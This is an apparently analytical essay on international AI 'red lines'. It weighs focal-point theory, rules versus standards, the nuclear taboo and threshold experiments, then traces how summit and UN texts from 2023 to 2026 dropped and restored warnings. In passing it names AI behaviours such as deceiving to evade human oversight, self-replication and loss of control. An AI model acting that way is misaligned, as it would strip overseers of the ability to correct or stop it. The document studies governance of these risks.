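The growing number of lists is another difficulty. Schelling argues that a proposal can become a focal point even if the other side rejects it, provided no rival proposal creates ambiguity. In March 2024 the Beijing list had few rivals. Since then Zeng and colleagues have proposed four lines, the Shanghai AI Laboratory has drawn lines in seven areas, and the Global Call has published its own examples. Each is more specific than a general warning, but together they give governments several lists to choose from. Governments can at least negotiate openly, so they depend less on focal points than armies do.

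### Who notices when a limit weakens

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. According to *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the difference is that lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court or an official decides what a standard requires afterwards.

A standard such as "developers must take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm" can be diluted without changing its text. A minister could decide that reasonable care means labelling deepfakes, and opponents would have no amendment to vote against. But somebody who wants to get rid of a rule against giving AI launch authority has to delete it or write an exception, and anyone who compares the two versions can see the change and ask who wanted it. Standards are also weak against catastrophes because a ruling on what the law required comes too late if the harm was a pandemic.

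Kaplow treats the level of detail in a law as a separate matter. A rule can be short, and a long technical document can leave its most important word for somebody to interpret later. Several red lines are partly standards for this reason. For example, a regulator could weaken the Beijing line on power seeking by becoming more tolerant about what counts as "unduly". A company can weaken a numerical threshold in much the same way by keeping the number and choosing an easier test.

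The history of nuclear weapons offers better support for the idea that a clear line is hard to weaken without anyone noticing. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) recounts how President Eisenhower's Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, tried to get rid of the taboo on using them. In October 1953 Dulles told colleagues that "we must manage to remove the taboo". Within weeks Eisenhower had approved a policy document that treated nuclear weapons as just as available as other munitions, and six months later American officials told a NATO meeting that the weapons had in effect become conventional. The taboo survived, and in 1964 President Johnson declared that there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon". Dulles had to argue against the taboo outright, at least among officials, because he could not make it disappear by stretching the meaning of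 a word.

Schelling is less confident about such barriers. He warns that all-or-none thresholds are "often susceptible to undermining", because an official who dislikes one can try to weaken it when little is at stake and benefit later. He cites the historian McGeorge Bundy's suggestion that Dulles and Admiral Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw defending the besieged French at Dien Bien Phu in Indochina partly as a chance to make atomic bombs internationally acceptable. With AI, the first exception might be a military laboratory letting a system copy itself inside a closed network. People would notice but might not object, since that particular experiment could well be safe.

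It is also unclear how closely a written AI prohibition could match the nuclear taboo's strength. The taboo was a tacit convention, and Schelling thinks these are sometimes harder to destroy than explicit ones because they exist in people's minds "rather than on destructible paper". AI red lines exist mostly as written text. The redrafting of government and UN texts since 2023 is a more direct test of whether writing a prohibition down helps it resist dilution.

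### Adding items without displacing the old ones

Specific prohibitions give some protection against reinterpretation. Adding a prohibition to a list leaves the wording of the others intact, just as a criminal code can contain thousands of offences and still forbid murder. By contrast, each new group that adopts a phrase like "AI safety" can stretch its meaning.

Specific prohibitions give much less protection against crowding. The ban on murder remains effective in a long criminal code because police and courts already exist, and they give murder priority over littering. A new international red line starts without such institutions. Diplomats have to agree on the wording, scientists have to devise a test, and somebody has to pay the inspectors. Every other line on the list needs the same people and money.

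Specific wording doesn't keep a list short, either, because supporters of any cause can phrase their demands that way. In July 2026 GPD (2026), a digital-rights organisation, called for enforceable red lines on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and manipulative AI. It wants such lines to become "the minimum common denominator for accountability", which is nearly the Global Call's phrase applied to different concerns. People who worry mainly about catastrophe also broaden their lists. At the Seoul summit in 2024, Brian Tse of Concordia AI asked ministers to define "concrete red lines". He suggested they draw inspiration from the Beijing list and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, and he listed the declaration's main concerns as large-scale disinformation, cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Global Call's own list of examples has also grown since its launch.

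An arithmetic illustration, with invented numbers, shows the effect. Suppose negotiators have 100 hours and treat every item equally. If their list has five items, all of them about catastrophic risk, each item gets 20 hours and catastrophic risk gets all 100. If twenty other items join, each of the 25 gets 4 hours. The five catastrophic items now have 20 hours between them, or a fifth of the total. In general, k catastrophic items on a list of n hold a share of

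k / n,

and the precision of the wording appears nowhere in the formula.

Lengthening a list of prohibitions could do more damage than the reduced time per item suggests, because negotiators might not finish any of them. Suppose they have 100 hours, and it takes 10 hours to settle the definition, test and consequence for one prohibition. They could finish five prohibitions with 50 hours left. If they instead divided the time equally among 25, they would spend 4 hours on each and leave every one missing its definition, test or consequence.

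Negotiators can give some items more time than others. To reserve half of the hours for catastrophic risk under the longer list, they would have to spend four times as long on each catastrophic item as on each of the others, or sixteen times as long to reserve four-fifths. Someone would have to defend that ranking against the supporters of twenty other causes.

The case for a broad coalition is that it can increase the total number of hours. If the longer list attracted enough governments and organisations to provide 500 hours, catastrophic risk would get a fifth of them, or 100 hours, which is as much as it started with. A list five times as long therefore has to attract at least five times the effort to avoid reducing the time spent on the original concern.

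### Whether a line holds when the technology reaches it

Schelling argues that combatants may respect a limit because they can't be sure of finding another one in time if they break it. The nuclear taboo held even when a nuclear power was losing a war. In his Nobel lecture, Schelling recalls no public discussion of whether the Soviet Union might use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat in its long and humiliating campaign in Afghanistan.

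Experiments on climate cooperation offer more controlled evidence that people keep to a limit better when they know exactly where it is. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, had 500 students at the University of Magdeburg play a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 10 poker chips at €0.10 and up to 10 more at €1, and put them into a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid each member €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. Players first made nonbinding pledges and then contributed.

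In one version, every player knew that the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 from each player. Fifteen chips cost a player €6. Each player took home €32.50 if the group reached the threshold exactly with equal contributions, and €16 if nobody contributed. In the other versions, players knew only a range, and a computerised wheel picked the threshold from it afterwards. Every range was centred on 150, so the average threshold was the same in all versions.

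Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would collapse once the range was wider than about 16 chips. To see why, take a group whose pool has reached the top of the range, where it is completely safe. A player who holds back one €1 chip saves €0.95, since the chip would have paid back €0.05. If the range is 10 chips wide, the missing chip creates a one-in-ten chance of losing €15. That is an expected loss of €1.50, so it is better to contribute. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chance is one in twenty and the expected loss is only €0.75, so a selfish player holds the chip back. The others can reason in the same way, and the pool shrinks. The two amounts are equal when the width of the range is

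15 / 0.95 ≈ 15.8 chips.

The results fell on either side of that line, as predicted.

| Threshold, in chips | Groups that avoided the loss, out of ten | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 for certain; 1 reduced the probability of loss by 7% | 18% |

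In an earlier experiment, published in 2012, the same two economists tested uncertainty about the threshold's location separately from uncertainty about the damage from crossing it. Cooperation collapsed when the location was uncertain, but uncertainty about the damage had no effect on it.

Some of this plausibly applies to AI. General warnings tend to emphasise how terrible a catastrophe would be, but the 2012 result suggests that knowing how severe the damage would be helps cooperation less than knowing precisely where it begins. The figures on pledges also give reason to doubt voluntary commitments. When the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, people still made pledges, but fewer than one in five kept them. A modest gain in precision may not help either. Groups whose players knew that the threshold lay between 135 and 165 also failed, even though they had far better information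 than groups given the widest range.

The main difference is that the threshold in the game represented a natural one, and players who fell short lost their money automatically. People draw red lines, and crossing one has no consequence unless it coincides with a real danger or somebody enforces it. Drafters can state a rule precisely and still not know at what level of ability an AI system would escape human control. Barrett and Dannenberg could cite a range for one climate danger point, between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, but AI researchers have no agreed unit for stating such a range.

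Barrett and Dannenberg recommend enforcement when the danger point is this uncertain, and cite the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as an example that worked. The Beijing scientists similarly suggested shutting countries with inadequate rules out of global markets. If countries respect a red line because of such a penalty, precise wording matters chiefly because it lets everyone see when the penalty is due.

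The game differs from AI development in other ways. A generous player could make up for a mean one, but careful developers can't make up for a rival that releases an uncontrollable system. The players were equals with €15 to lose, whereas a company that crosses a line first may expect to gain a great deal. The players also had only one issue to deal with, so the game provides no evidence about crowding.

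Gas warfare raises the same doubt about enforcement. Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* quotes a passage in which Schelling denies that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 by itself explains why armies did not use gas in the Second World War. The treaty gave both sides an agreement they could keep if they wished, and the threat of retaliation in kind enforced it. Retaliation works less well against an AI developer. If one laboratory fully automates its research and its rivals do the same in response, they start a race instead of punishing the offender. Developers have now brought models close to several of their own thresholds, and the short record of what they did is better evidence than either gas warfare or poker chips.

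### What a bright line costs

The Global Call's organisers describe red lines as a practical step against severe risks "while allowing safe innovation to continue". The claim about innovation is most convincing for limits on how people use AI in a few extreme settings. For example, hardly any company's revenue depends on letting AI launch missiles, so banning that use would do little to hold back commercial development.

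Keeping the nuclear line meant giving up civilian uses of nuclear explosives. Schelling mentions plans to blast new river beds in northern Russia and a bypass canal for the Nile, and a 1970s proposal to generate clean electricity by detonating tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. The decisive argument against the canal and river beds was that they would accustom the world to nuclear explosions. American arms controllers and energy analysts rejected the power stations without discussing their merits, because they thought even "good" thermonuclear explosions were bad. The United States and the Soviet Union also spent heavily on non-nuclear forces in Europe, which Schelling regards as an unacknowledged form of arms control.

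That refusal to discuss merits was probably part of the taboo's strength. An official who weighs the merits of each proposal to dig a canal with nuclear explosives is already applying a case-by-case standard instead of a rule. But the refusal also means that nobody checks whether an exception would have been worthwhile, and with AI the forgone benefits could be much larger than those of a few canals. For example, a system that finds weaknesses in software without human help is useful to the people who repair the software as well as to attackers.

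Kaplow discusses a related cost, which is that a rule written in advance will forbid some harmless acts and permit some harmful ones that fall just outside its wording. Segerie accepts that some proposed red lines are "pretty useless" and that others might even do net harm. He conceded this after a critic quoted a red line that a representative had proposed at the UN Security Council, under which AI must never lower the barriers to acquiring or deploying prohibited weapons. Taken literally, this could forbid a translation program that makes foreign chemistry papers readable.

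Limits on the behaviour of AI systems could be far more disruptive than limits on use. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site that supports the campaign, would require developers to prove that their systems will stay within the lines. It concedes that developers "probably" cannot do so for many systems based on large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, and expects that a proper analysis would show such systems crossing the lines. A government that applied the requirement strictly would have to keep many leading AI products off the market until somebody invented a safer design.

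The article accepts this consequence, arguing that nuclear power regulators set the required level of safety according to what the public needs, whether or not an operator yet knows how to build a plant that meets it. The argument is consistent, and it may be right if the alternative is a serious risk of extinction. For people who put that risk much lower, the consequence is clearly unacceptable. The fifth premise therefore depends on how large the risk is, which is the disagreement that a named prohibition was supposed to let the parties set aside.

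### Deciding what may join the list

A list of red lines can become crowded even if each one is specific, so it also needs a criterion for deciding which items may be added.

The Global Call's FAQ contains two possible criteria for choosing red lines. The organisers write that the primary purpose of red lines is to prevent "the most severe and potentially irreversible harms", which would make severity the test. But they introduce their examples as boundaries that "can command broad international consensus", and a consensus test gives a different list. A ban on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse passes that test easily, because no government defends such images. A limit on AI that improves itself is harder to agree on, because governments want the benefits of faster research. Choosing red lines by consensus may help states to agree on a list, but it also tends to broaden the list, because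 the easiest additions are familiar wrongs that most countries already condemn.

Other definitions are just as open-ended. The article on the OECD's site describes red lines as covering what is too dangerous, too high-risk or too "unethical" to permit, and almost any serious wrong is unethical. GPD's criterion is more coherent, since the practices on its list all "undermine autonomy and reduce individuals to objects of control". That works well for a list about human rights, but it would exclude a pandemic caused by an engineered virus.

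A rule could require anyone proposing a red line for catastrophic risk to describe how crossing it might lead to mass death, or an irreversible loss of human control, on a national or global scale. The rule would admit bans on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons and on AI help with biological weapons. It would exclude predictive policing and images of child abuse, although these may well deserve stronger laws than they have. Some cases would be hard to decide. One armed drone that chooses its own targets kills few people, but a million could kill a great many. A government with total surveillance might become impossible to remove, even though human beings would still be in control.

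An inventive advocate can connect nearly any harm to a catastrophe by adding enough steps. The admission rule is therefore a standard in Kaplow's sense, because much of its content is settled only when someone proposes an item and someone else decides whether to admit it. The words "might lead to" bring back the risk of quiet reinterpretation that the named prohibitions were meant to remove.

A cap on the number of items would be harder to stretch. If a list may hold only seven lines, supporters of an eighth have to say which existing line should go, and people will notice that argument. A cap without an admission rule would be risky, because a popular new line could replace an unpopular one on loss of control. A cap and an admission rule together can tolerate mistakes. Suppose the rule wrongly admits one in ten of the twenty extra items in the illustration above. The list then has seven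 items, and the five catastrophic ones keep 71% of the attention instead of 20%.

Limiting the list to catastrophic AI risks loses partners. A children's charity, for example, has little reason to campaign for a list that deliberately excludes children's safety. Each cause could keep a separate list, with its own rule for what belongs on it, and the groups could still support one another's bills. But they would still compete for time in the same legislatures and summits, which are not bound by any list's rule.

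## General warnings and named limits in government and UN texts, 2023 to 2026

Governments held four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026, at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and each produced a joint text. Three more official texts on AI risk followed between July and November 2026. These texts allow a rough test of the premise that people notice when somebody drops a specific limit, while a general warning can fade without anyone objecting.

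Governments warned of catastrophic or severe harm in several of these texts. In one, ministers also promised to name the thresholds at which a risk becomes severe. The warning disappeared in 2025 and returned in late 2026. The promise lapsed and no later text renewed it, but critics in 2025 objected mainly to the missing warning.

### A warning at Bletchley and a promise at Seoul

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable AI models.

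The countries that signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration promised research, evaluation and more summits, but they prohibited nothing and left each country free to classify risks according to its "national circumstances". The declaration's agenda was also broad. It opens with housing, jobs, health, food security and climate, and only one sentence warns of catastrophe.

In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*. They replaced "catastrophic" with the milder "severe", but described two kinds of dangerous capability: the ability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons, and the ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for example through deception or by replicating without explicit human approval.

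Two months earlier, the scientists in Beijing had said that much the same abilities should be forbidden. The ministers recognised only that such abilities could pose severe risks without mitigation. Their wording on weapons also does not cover a government that uses AI to develop a nerve agent, although they affirmed the existing conventions on chemical and biological weapons.

Near the end of the Seoul statement, ministers said they planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They would do this "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. AI companies made separate commitments at Seoul about their own thresholds.

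The governments' pledge was weak because officials could have kept it by circulating a proposal that every minister then rejected. Still, it had a subject, a group of governments responsible for it and a date, and no other text from the four summits had all three.

The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented the thresholds as a main result of the summit. Computer Weekly's headline, *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*, went further than the ministers had. China did not join the agreements, though it attended the ministerial meetings, according to MLex (2024).

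### The deadline passes at Paris and Delhi

At France's AI Action Summit in February 2025, governments adopted a *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, which the Council of the European Union (2025) had circulated to delegations a few days earlier. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counts 61 signatories to the statement, including China, France, Germany and India. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign.

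The Seoul ministers had hoped to have their proposals for thresholds ready by the Paris summit. In *Paris AI Summit summary*, Ali Knott, a computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington, finds nothing concrete about AI risks or safety in the summit's statement, and notes that it does not even mention the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley. If officials had drafted any thresholds, they left them out of the statement.

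The declaration that governments endorsed at the next summit, the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi, moved further away from catastrophic risk. It does not contain the words "risk" or "safety", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. Its most relevant section is a short one on "Secure and Trusted AI", one of seven themes, which also include skills, science, energy efficiency and economic growth.

One phrase in that section shows how general language can weaken. At Bletchley, governments had called "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" and of ways to address them "especially urgent". In Delhi, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". "Risks" had become "security aspects" and "especially urgent" had become "important", though a diplomat could defend either change as a matter of style.

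The Indian embassy lists 89 endorsers of the Delhi text: 87 countries, the EU and a UN development fund. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91. The embassy's list includes the United States, China and Russia, as well as all but two (Nigeria and Türkiye) of the 27 countries whose ministers had promised thresholds at Seoul. The Delhi text does not include that promise, but the 25 countries did not have to withdraw it to endorse the text.

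### Who noticed

Many people noticed that the Paris statement left out concerns governments had raised at Bletchley. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said it "completely ignores the scientific and political consensus" they had reached there on smarter-than-human AI. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, describes discussions of risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised". Organisations that wanted to present on security threats or company safety frameworks had to do so in hotels around the city.

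The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. The American objection, by contrast, was to over-regulation, which Vice President JD Vance warned delegates could hold the industry back, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*.

None of these objections was about the thresholds. Tegmark appealed to the general warning governments had issued at Bletchley, although the Seoul pledge was more recent and more specific, and its deadline had just arrived. Britain had co-chaired the Seoul summit and publicised the pledge in a press release, yet its stated reasons for refusing to sign the Paris statement did not include the missing threshold proposals. Australia had made the threshold pledge nine months earlier, and its Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action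 Summit statement* describes the new text as building on the work of Bletchley and Seoul.

The loss of a vague warning caused more public protest than the failure of a commitment with a deadline. This is roughly the reverse of what the premise predicts, although someone may well have asked about the thresholds in a closed meeting.

Supporters of red lines can reasonably reply that the ministers had only promised to write limits, so there was no limit to delete. When John Foster Dulles wanted to get rid of the nuclear taboo, he had to argue against it because it already existed. A host who wants to avoid writing thresholds only has to put other topics on the programme. The premise may therefore hold for a prohibition already in force but not for a promise to draft one.

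### Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 drew delegations from 163 countries and did not require any government to sign anything. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary of what participants had discussed and where their views seemed to be converging.

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* lists the recurring themes as bridging AI divides, strengthening capacity and infrastructure, protecting human rights and children, and promoting cooperation. The list includes neither catastrophic harm nor any prohibition, but some delegations may have raised both, since it covers only themes that many speakers raised.

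Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI presented a preliminary report to participants on the opening day, warning that safeguards were failing to keep pace with the technology. UN Secretary-General António Guterres named safety first among four priorities, ahead of human rights, capacity and transparency. The other priorities seem to be crowding the safety concern more than changing its meaning.

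### The warning returns without the limits

The tone changed in September, when the leaders of more than 20 countries issued a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, warning that AI could develop faster than people's ability to control it. They asked for binding safety measures, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) adds that they wanted mandatory testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a new institution under the UN.

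Two days later the UN Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support. His example was a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, which is clearly a red line on how AI is used.

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron gathered governments and companies for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories referred to both September events and restored much of the vocabulary missing from the 2025 statement. The full text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), covers misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment,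 including loss of control".

The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publication of non-sensitive results and better alerts about serious incidents. Developers promised mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This is the most specific commitment in the text and could matter a great deal in an emergency, but it does not define when a developer must shut a model down.

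The declaration contains no threshold, prohibition or deadline. Anthropic signed it, but it omits the ban on AI-developed biological weapons that Amodei had proposed in September. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". This time the missing limits did draw criticism. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes the lack of shared risk limits and reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks the declaration is too weak.

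The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the "Frontier Safety Commitments" that companies made in Seoul, but not the ministers' pledge. Nine governments, including Japan and the United Kingdom, had signed by the time the Dutch government posted its copy. Five of the nine had themselves promised thresholds in 2024.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as the original signatories. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among them. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

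The official copies also differ by a word. The Canadian copy calls for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management", and the Dutch and French copies add "verification". The added word has little effect, because the signatories did not specify what anyone would verify.

Guterres made the last proposal on 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. He asked UN members to begin talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he wanted them to develop it within a year. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models and help for countries that need it, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Negotiators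 could later set limits in these areas, but Guterres did not propose any for frontier models.

The UN Secretary-General was much more specific about war. The next day he told the Security Council that integrating AI with nuclear command was "a recipe for catastrophe" and that humans alone must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also repeated his call for a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. His proposals reflect that it is easier to specify which military decisions may not be delegated to machines than to limit how capable machines may become.

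Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so other people will have to hold governments to his deadline. The Bridgetown summit also issued a Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. This aim is worthwhile but very different from what "AI safety" meant at Bletchley. However, participants separately urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

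### The seven texts compared

| Text | Who signed | General warning | Named limit | Deadline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Yes: "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | None | None | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China | Yes: "severe risks" | Promised: thresholds to follow, with two kinds of capability described | An "ambition" to have proposals before the 2025 summit | None |
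| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 61 signatories, including China but not the US or UK | None | None | None | None |
| Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 89 endorsers, including the US and China | None | None | None | None |
| Geneva co-chairs' summary, July 2026 | Nobody; 163 countries sent delegations | Not a recurring theme | Not a recurring theme | None reported | None reported |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 governments at first, 18 two weeks later; the US and China were not among the first signatories | Yes: "loss of control" and weapons misuse | None, though developers promise shutdown mechanisms | None | None |
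| Guterres's framework proposal, November 2026 | Nobody; it is a proposal to UN members | Yes | None for frontier models | One year | None |

The table covers only seven texts, so it supports only modest conclusions. Ministers promised to name limits once, which gives us a single example of what happens to such promises. Governments did not adopt a complete red line in any of the seven texts, so we can't tell from them whether one would have been weakened or dropped at the Paris and Delhi summits.

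These texts are more informative about general warnings than about named limits. The warning of catastrophic harm was easy to drop, as critics of vague language would expect, but it was just as easy to restore because it obliged signatories to do very little. Within two months in autumn 2026, it was back before the Security Council and in a declaration that OpenAI and Anthropic signed. A commitment to thresholds would have been more valuable, but reviving it would have taken substantial negotiation.

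Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to agree to the Paris principles before they can sell in a market. This resembles the Beijing scientists' trade penalty, but the restriction would fall on companies instead of countries. It is a good way to enforce a limit, but the Paris principles don't yet contain one that a company could be caught crossing.

### Why the texts changed

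The simplest explanation is that the hosts changed. A host government chooses the theme, invites the speakers and usually controls the draft. France and India co-chaired the 2025 summit, and their officials ran a working group of 29 states that spent seven months preparing for it. Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes the group as "adopting a broad lens" and covering topics from technical standards to ethics guidelines. India held its own summit a year later and, in The Week's words, "widened the lens" again to show what AI could do for development.

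The hosts clearly mattered, but France complicates this explanation. Macron hosted both the 2025 summit, whose statement had nothing concrete on AI risk, and the 2026 meeting, held in the same city 21 months later, which produced a text about loss of control.

American policy changed too. The Biden administration joined the Bletchley and Seoul texts, and the Trump administration refused to sign the Paris one. This change probably doesn't explain everything that was dropped in 2025. The French and Indian working group must have started in about July 2024, before the American election, and the drafters are unlikely to have removed the thresholds to please a government that then refused to sign. American policy better explains the Delhi text, which an administration opposed to over-regulation could easily endorse because nearly everything in it was voluntary.

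Competition for investment gave hosts another reason to avoid talk of limits. RUSI's account of the Paris summit includes €109 billion of private investment in French AI, announced by Macron, and a €200 billion European fund. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, mentions "a $200 billion boost" in the same headline as the declaration. A government seeking investment from AI companies won't want to spend a summit discussing when those companies must stop. However, competition had not eased by November 2026, when the warnings returned, so it probably explains why the consequences column is empty better than it explains why the warnings came and went.

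The numbers are consistent with a wish to include developing countries. The number of countries endorsing the summit texts rose from 28 to 87 in a little over two years, and according to Guterres, 111 of the countries at Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Many of them came for reasons other than fear of catastrophe. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asks for capacity-building, finance and measurable progress. Getting 87 governments to endorse a text tends to mean removing whatever the most reluctant of them dislikes.

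Several developing countries have nonetheless supported limits. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and the Philippines all agreed to the Seoul wording on weapons and self-replication, and Sierra Leone signed the Paris Call. When asked at Bridgetown, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said it should be a condition of the sale. Her demand is more concrete than anything in the seven texts.

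Events probably did more than any of these to bring the warnings back. At Bridgetown, Guterres cited recent outages and cyberattacks, AI systems that had surprised their own developers, and alarm from leading companies themselves. The meetings were also different. About 50 people joined Macron's November discussions, and governments that disliked the text could stay away without blocking it. A small group of willing governments can agree on more than a summit that tries to include everyone, but the group in Paris still didn't agree on a threshold.

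The wording of the Seoul pledge may have had little to do with its failure. The organizers of the next summit had other aims, and the pledge did not require them to report on it. A clause requiring the French hosts to publish the proposals, or explain why there were none, might have protected the thresholds better than a more precise definition of "severe".

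## How the Global Call's list of red lines was drawn up and widened

The Paris summit passed without the thresholds that ministers had promised, and seven months later campaigners asked governments for something similar. On 22 September 2025 Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a UN meeting for the organisation's 80th anniversary. CeSIA, CHAI and The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, organised the call. The campaign's launch press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reports more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations as signatories. By July 2026 the campaign's website reported more than 300 people and 90 organisations, including PauseAI, ChildSafeNet, Peace Movement Aotearoa and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

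### A broad text without any red lines in it

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is four short paragraphs long. In the first, it lists six things that AI could make worse: engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of people "including children", security concerns, mass unemployment and human rights violations. In the second, it warns that people will find it increasingly hard to keep meaningful control of AI systems. In the last two, it asks governments to agree on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. Copies from February and July 2026 have the same wording.

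The agenda was therefore broad from the start. Of the six dangers in the first paragraph, only pandemics clearly meet the standard of mass death, though some security concerns might. The organisers considered using the word "extinction" but decided not to build the message around it, because they expected it to put off most of the heads of state and organisations they wanted. They instead chose loss of human control, a more concrete idea that covers what would come before most of the worst outcomes. This seems a good compromise, since loss of control is already half of the definition of catastrophic AI risk.

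The red lines appear only as examples in the website's FAQ. The organisers endorse none of them, leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats, and add that the FAQ may not reflect every signatory's views.

The text that people signed has stayed fixed, but it describes risks only in general terms. The specific examples are on a web page that the organisers can edit without going back to the signatories. This matters for dilution because a government that wanted to weaken a treaty would have to propose an amendment, whereas the campaign could add two examples to its list in 2026 without a vote.

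### The deadline in December 2026

In early December 2026, governments have not agreed on international red lines for AI, and they will almost certainly miss the campaign's deadline.

The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* proposed a timetable more modest than the text of the call. In the FAQ, they suggested that states endorse some initial red lines at the Delhi summit in February and define a clear set at the Geneva dialogue in July. By the end of the year, either the UN General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would launch them. Even if every step had succeeded, negotiations would still have been about to begin at the end of 2026. The Delhi declaration contained no red lines, and the co-chairs in Geneva did not list any prohibition among the dialogue's recurring themes.

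The closest governments came to adopting red lines was the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, issued on 22 September 2026, exactly a year after the Global Call's launch. Its signatories asked UN members to consider an international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The body would check whether red lines were being respected, but the consequence of crossing one would be a meeting of states, and nobody has agreed on the thresholds. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign.

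Two days later CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect reminded governments of the end-of-2026 deadline and urged them to open negotiations on thresholds "now". Others have since set later dates. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November António Guterres asked governments to establish safeguards by late 2027. The next day, according to Xinhua, he told the Security Council that cooperation meant agreeing on "common baselines for frontier AI systems", a looser aim than a list of prohibitions. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to broker a global agreement during its coming G20 presidency.

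People close to the campaign had seen the difficulty early. In December 2025, ten weeks after the launch, participants at a roundtable run by The Future Society broadly agreed that governments would probably avoid binding international constraints. They preferred to work through procurement, financing and sector-specific rules. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda on the Alignment Forum, lists as an open question what to do if the international red lines plan fails.

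### From eight examples to ten

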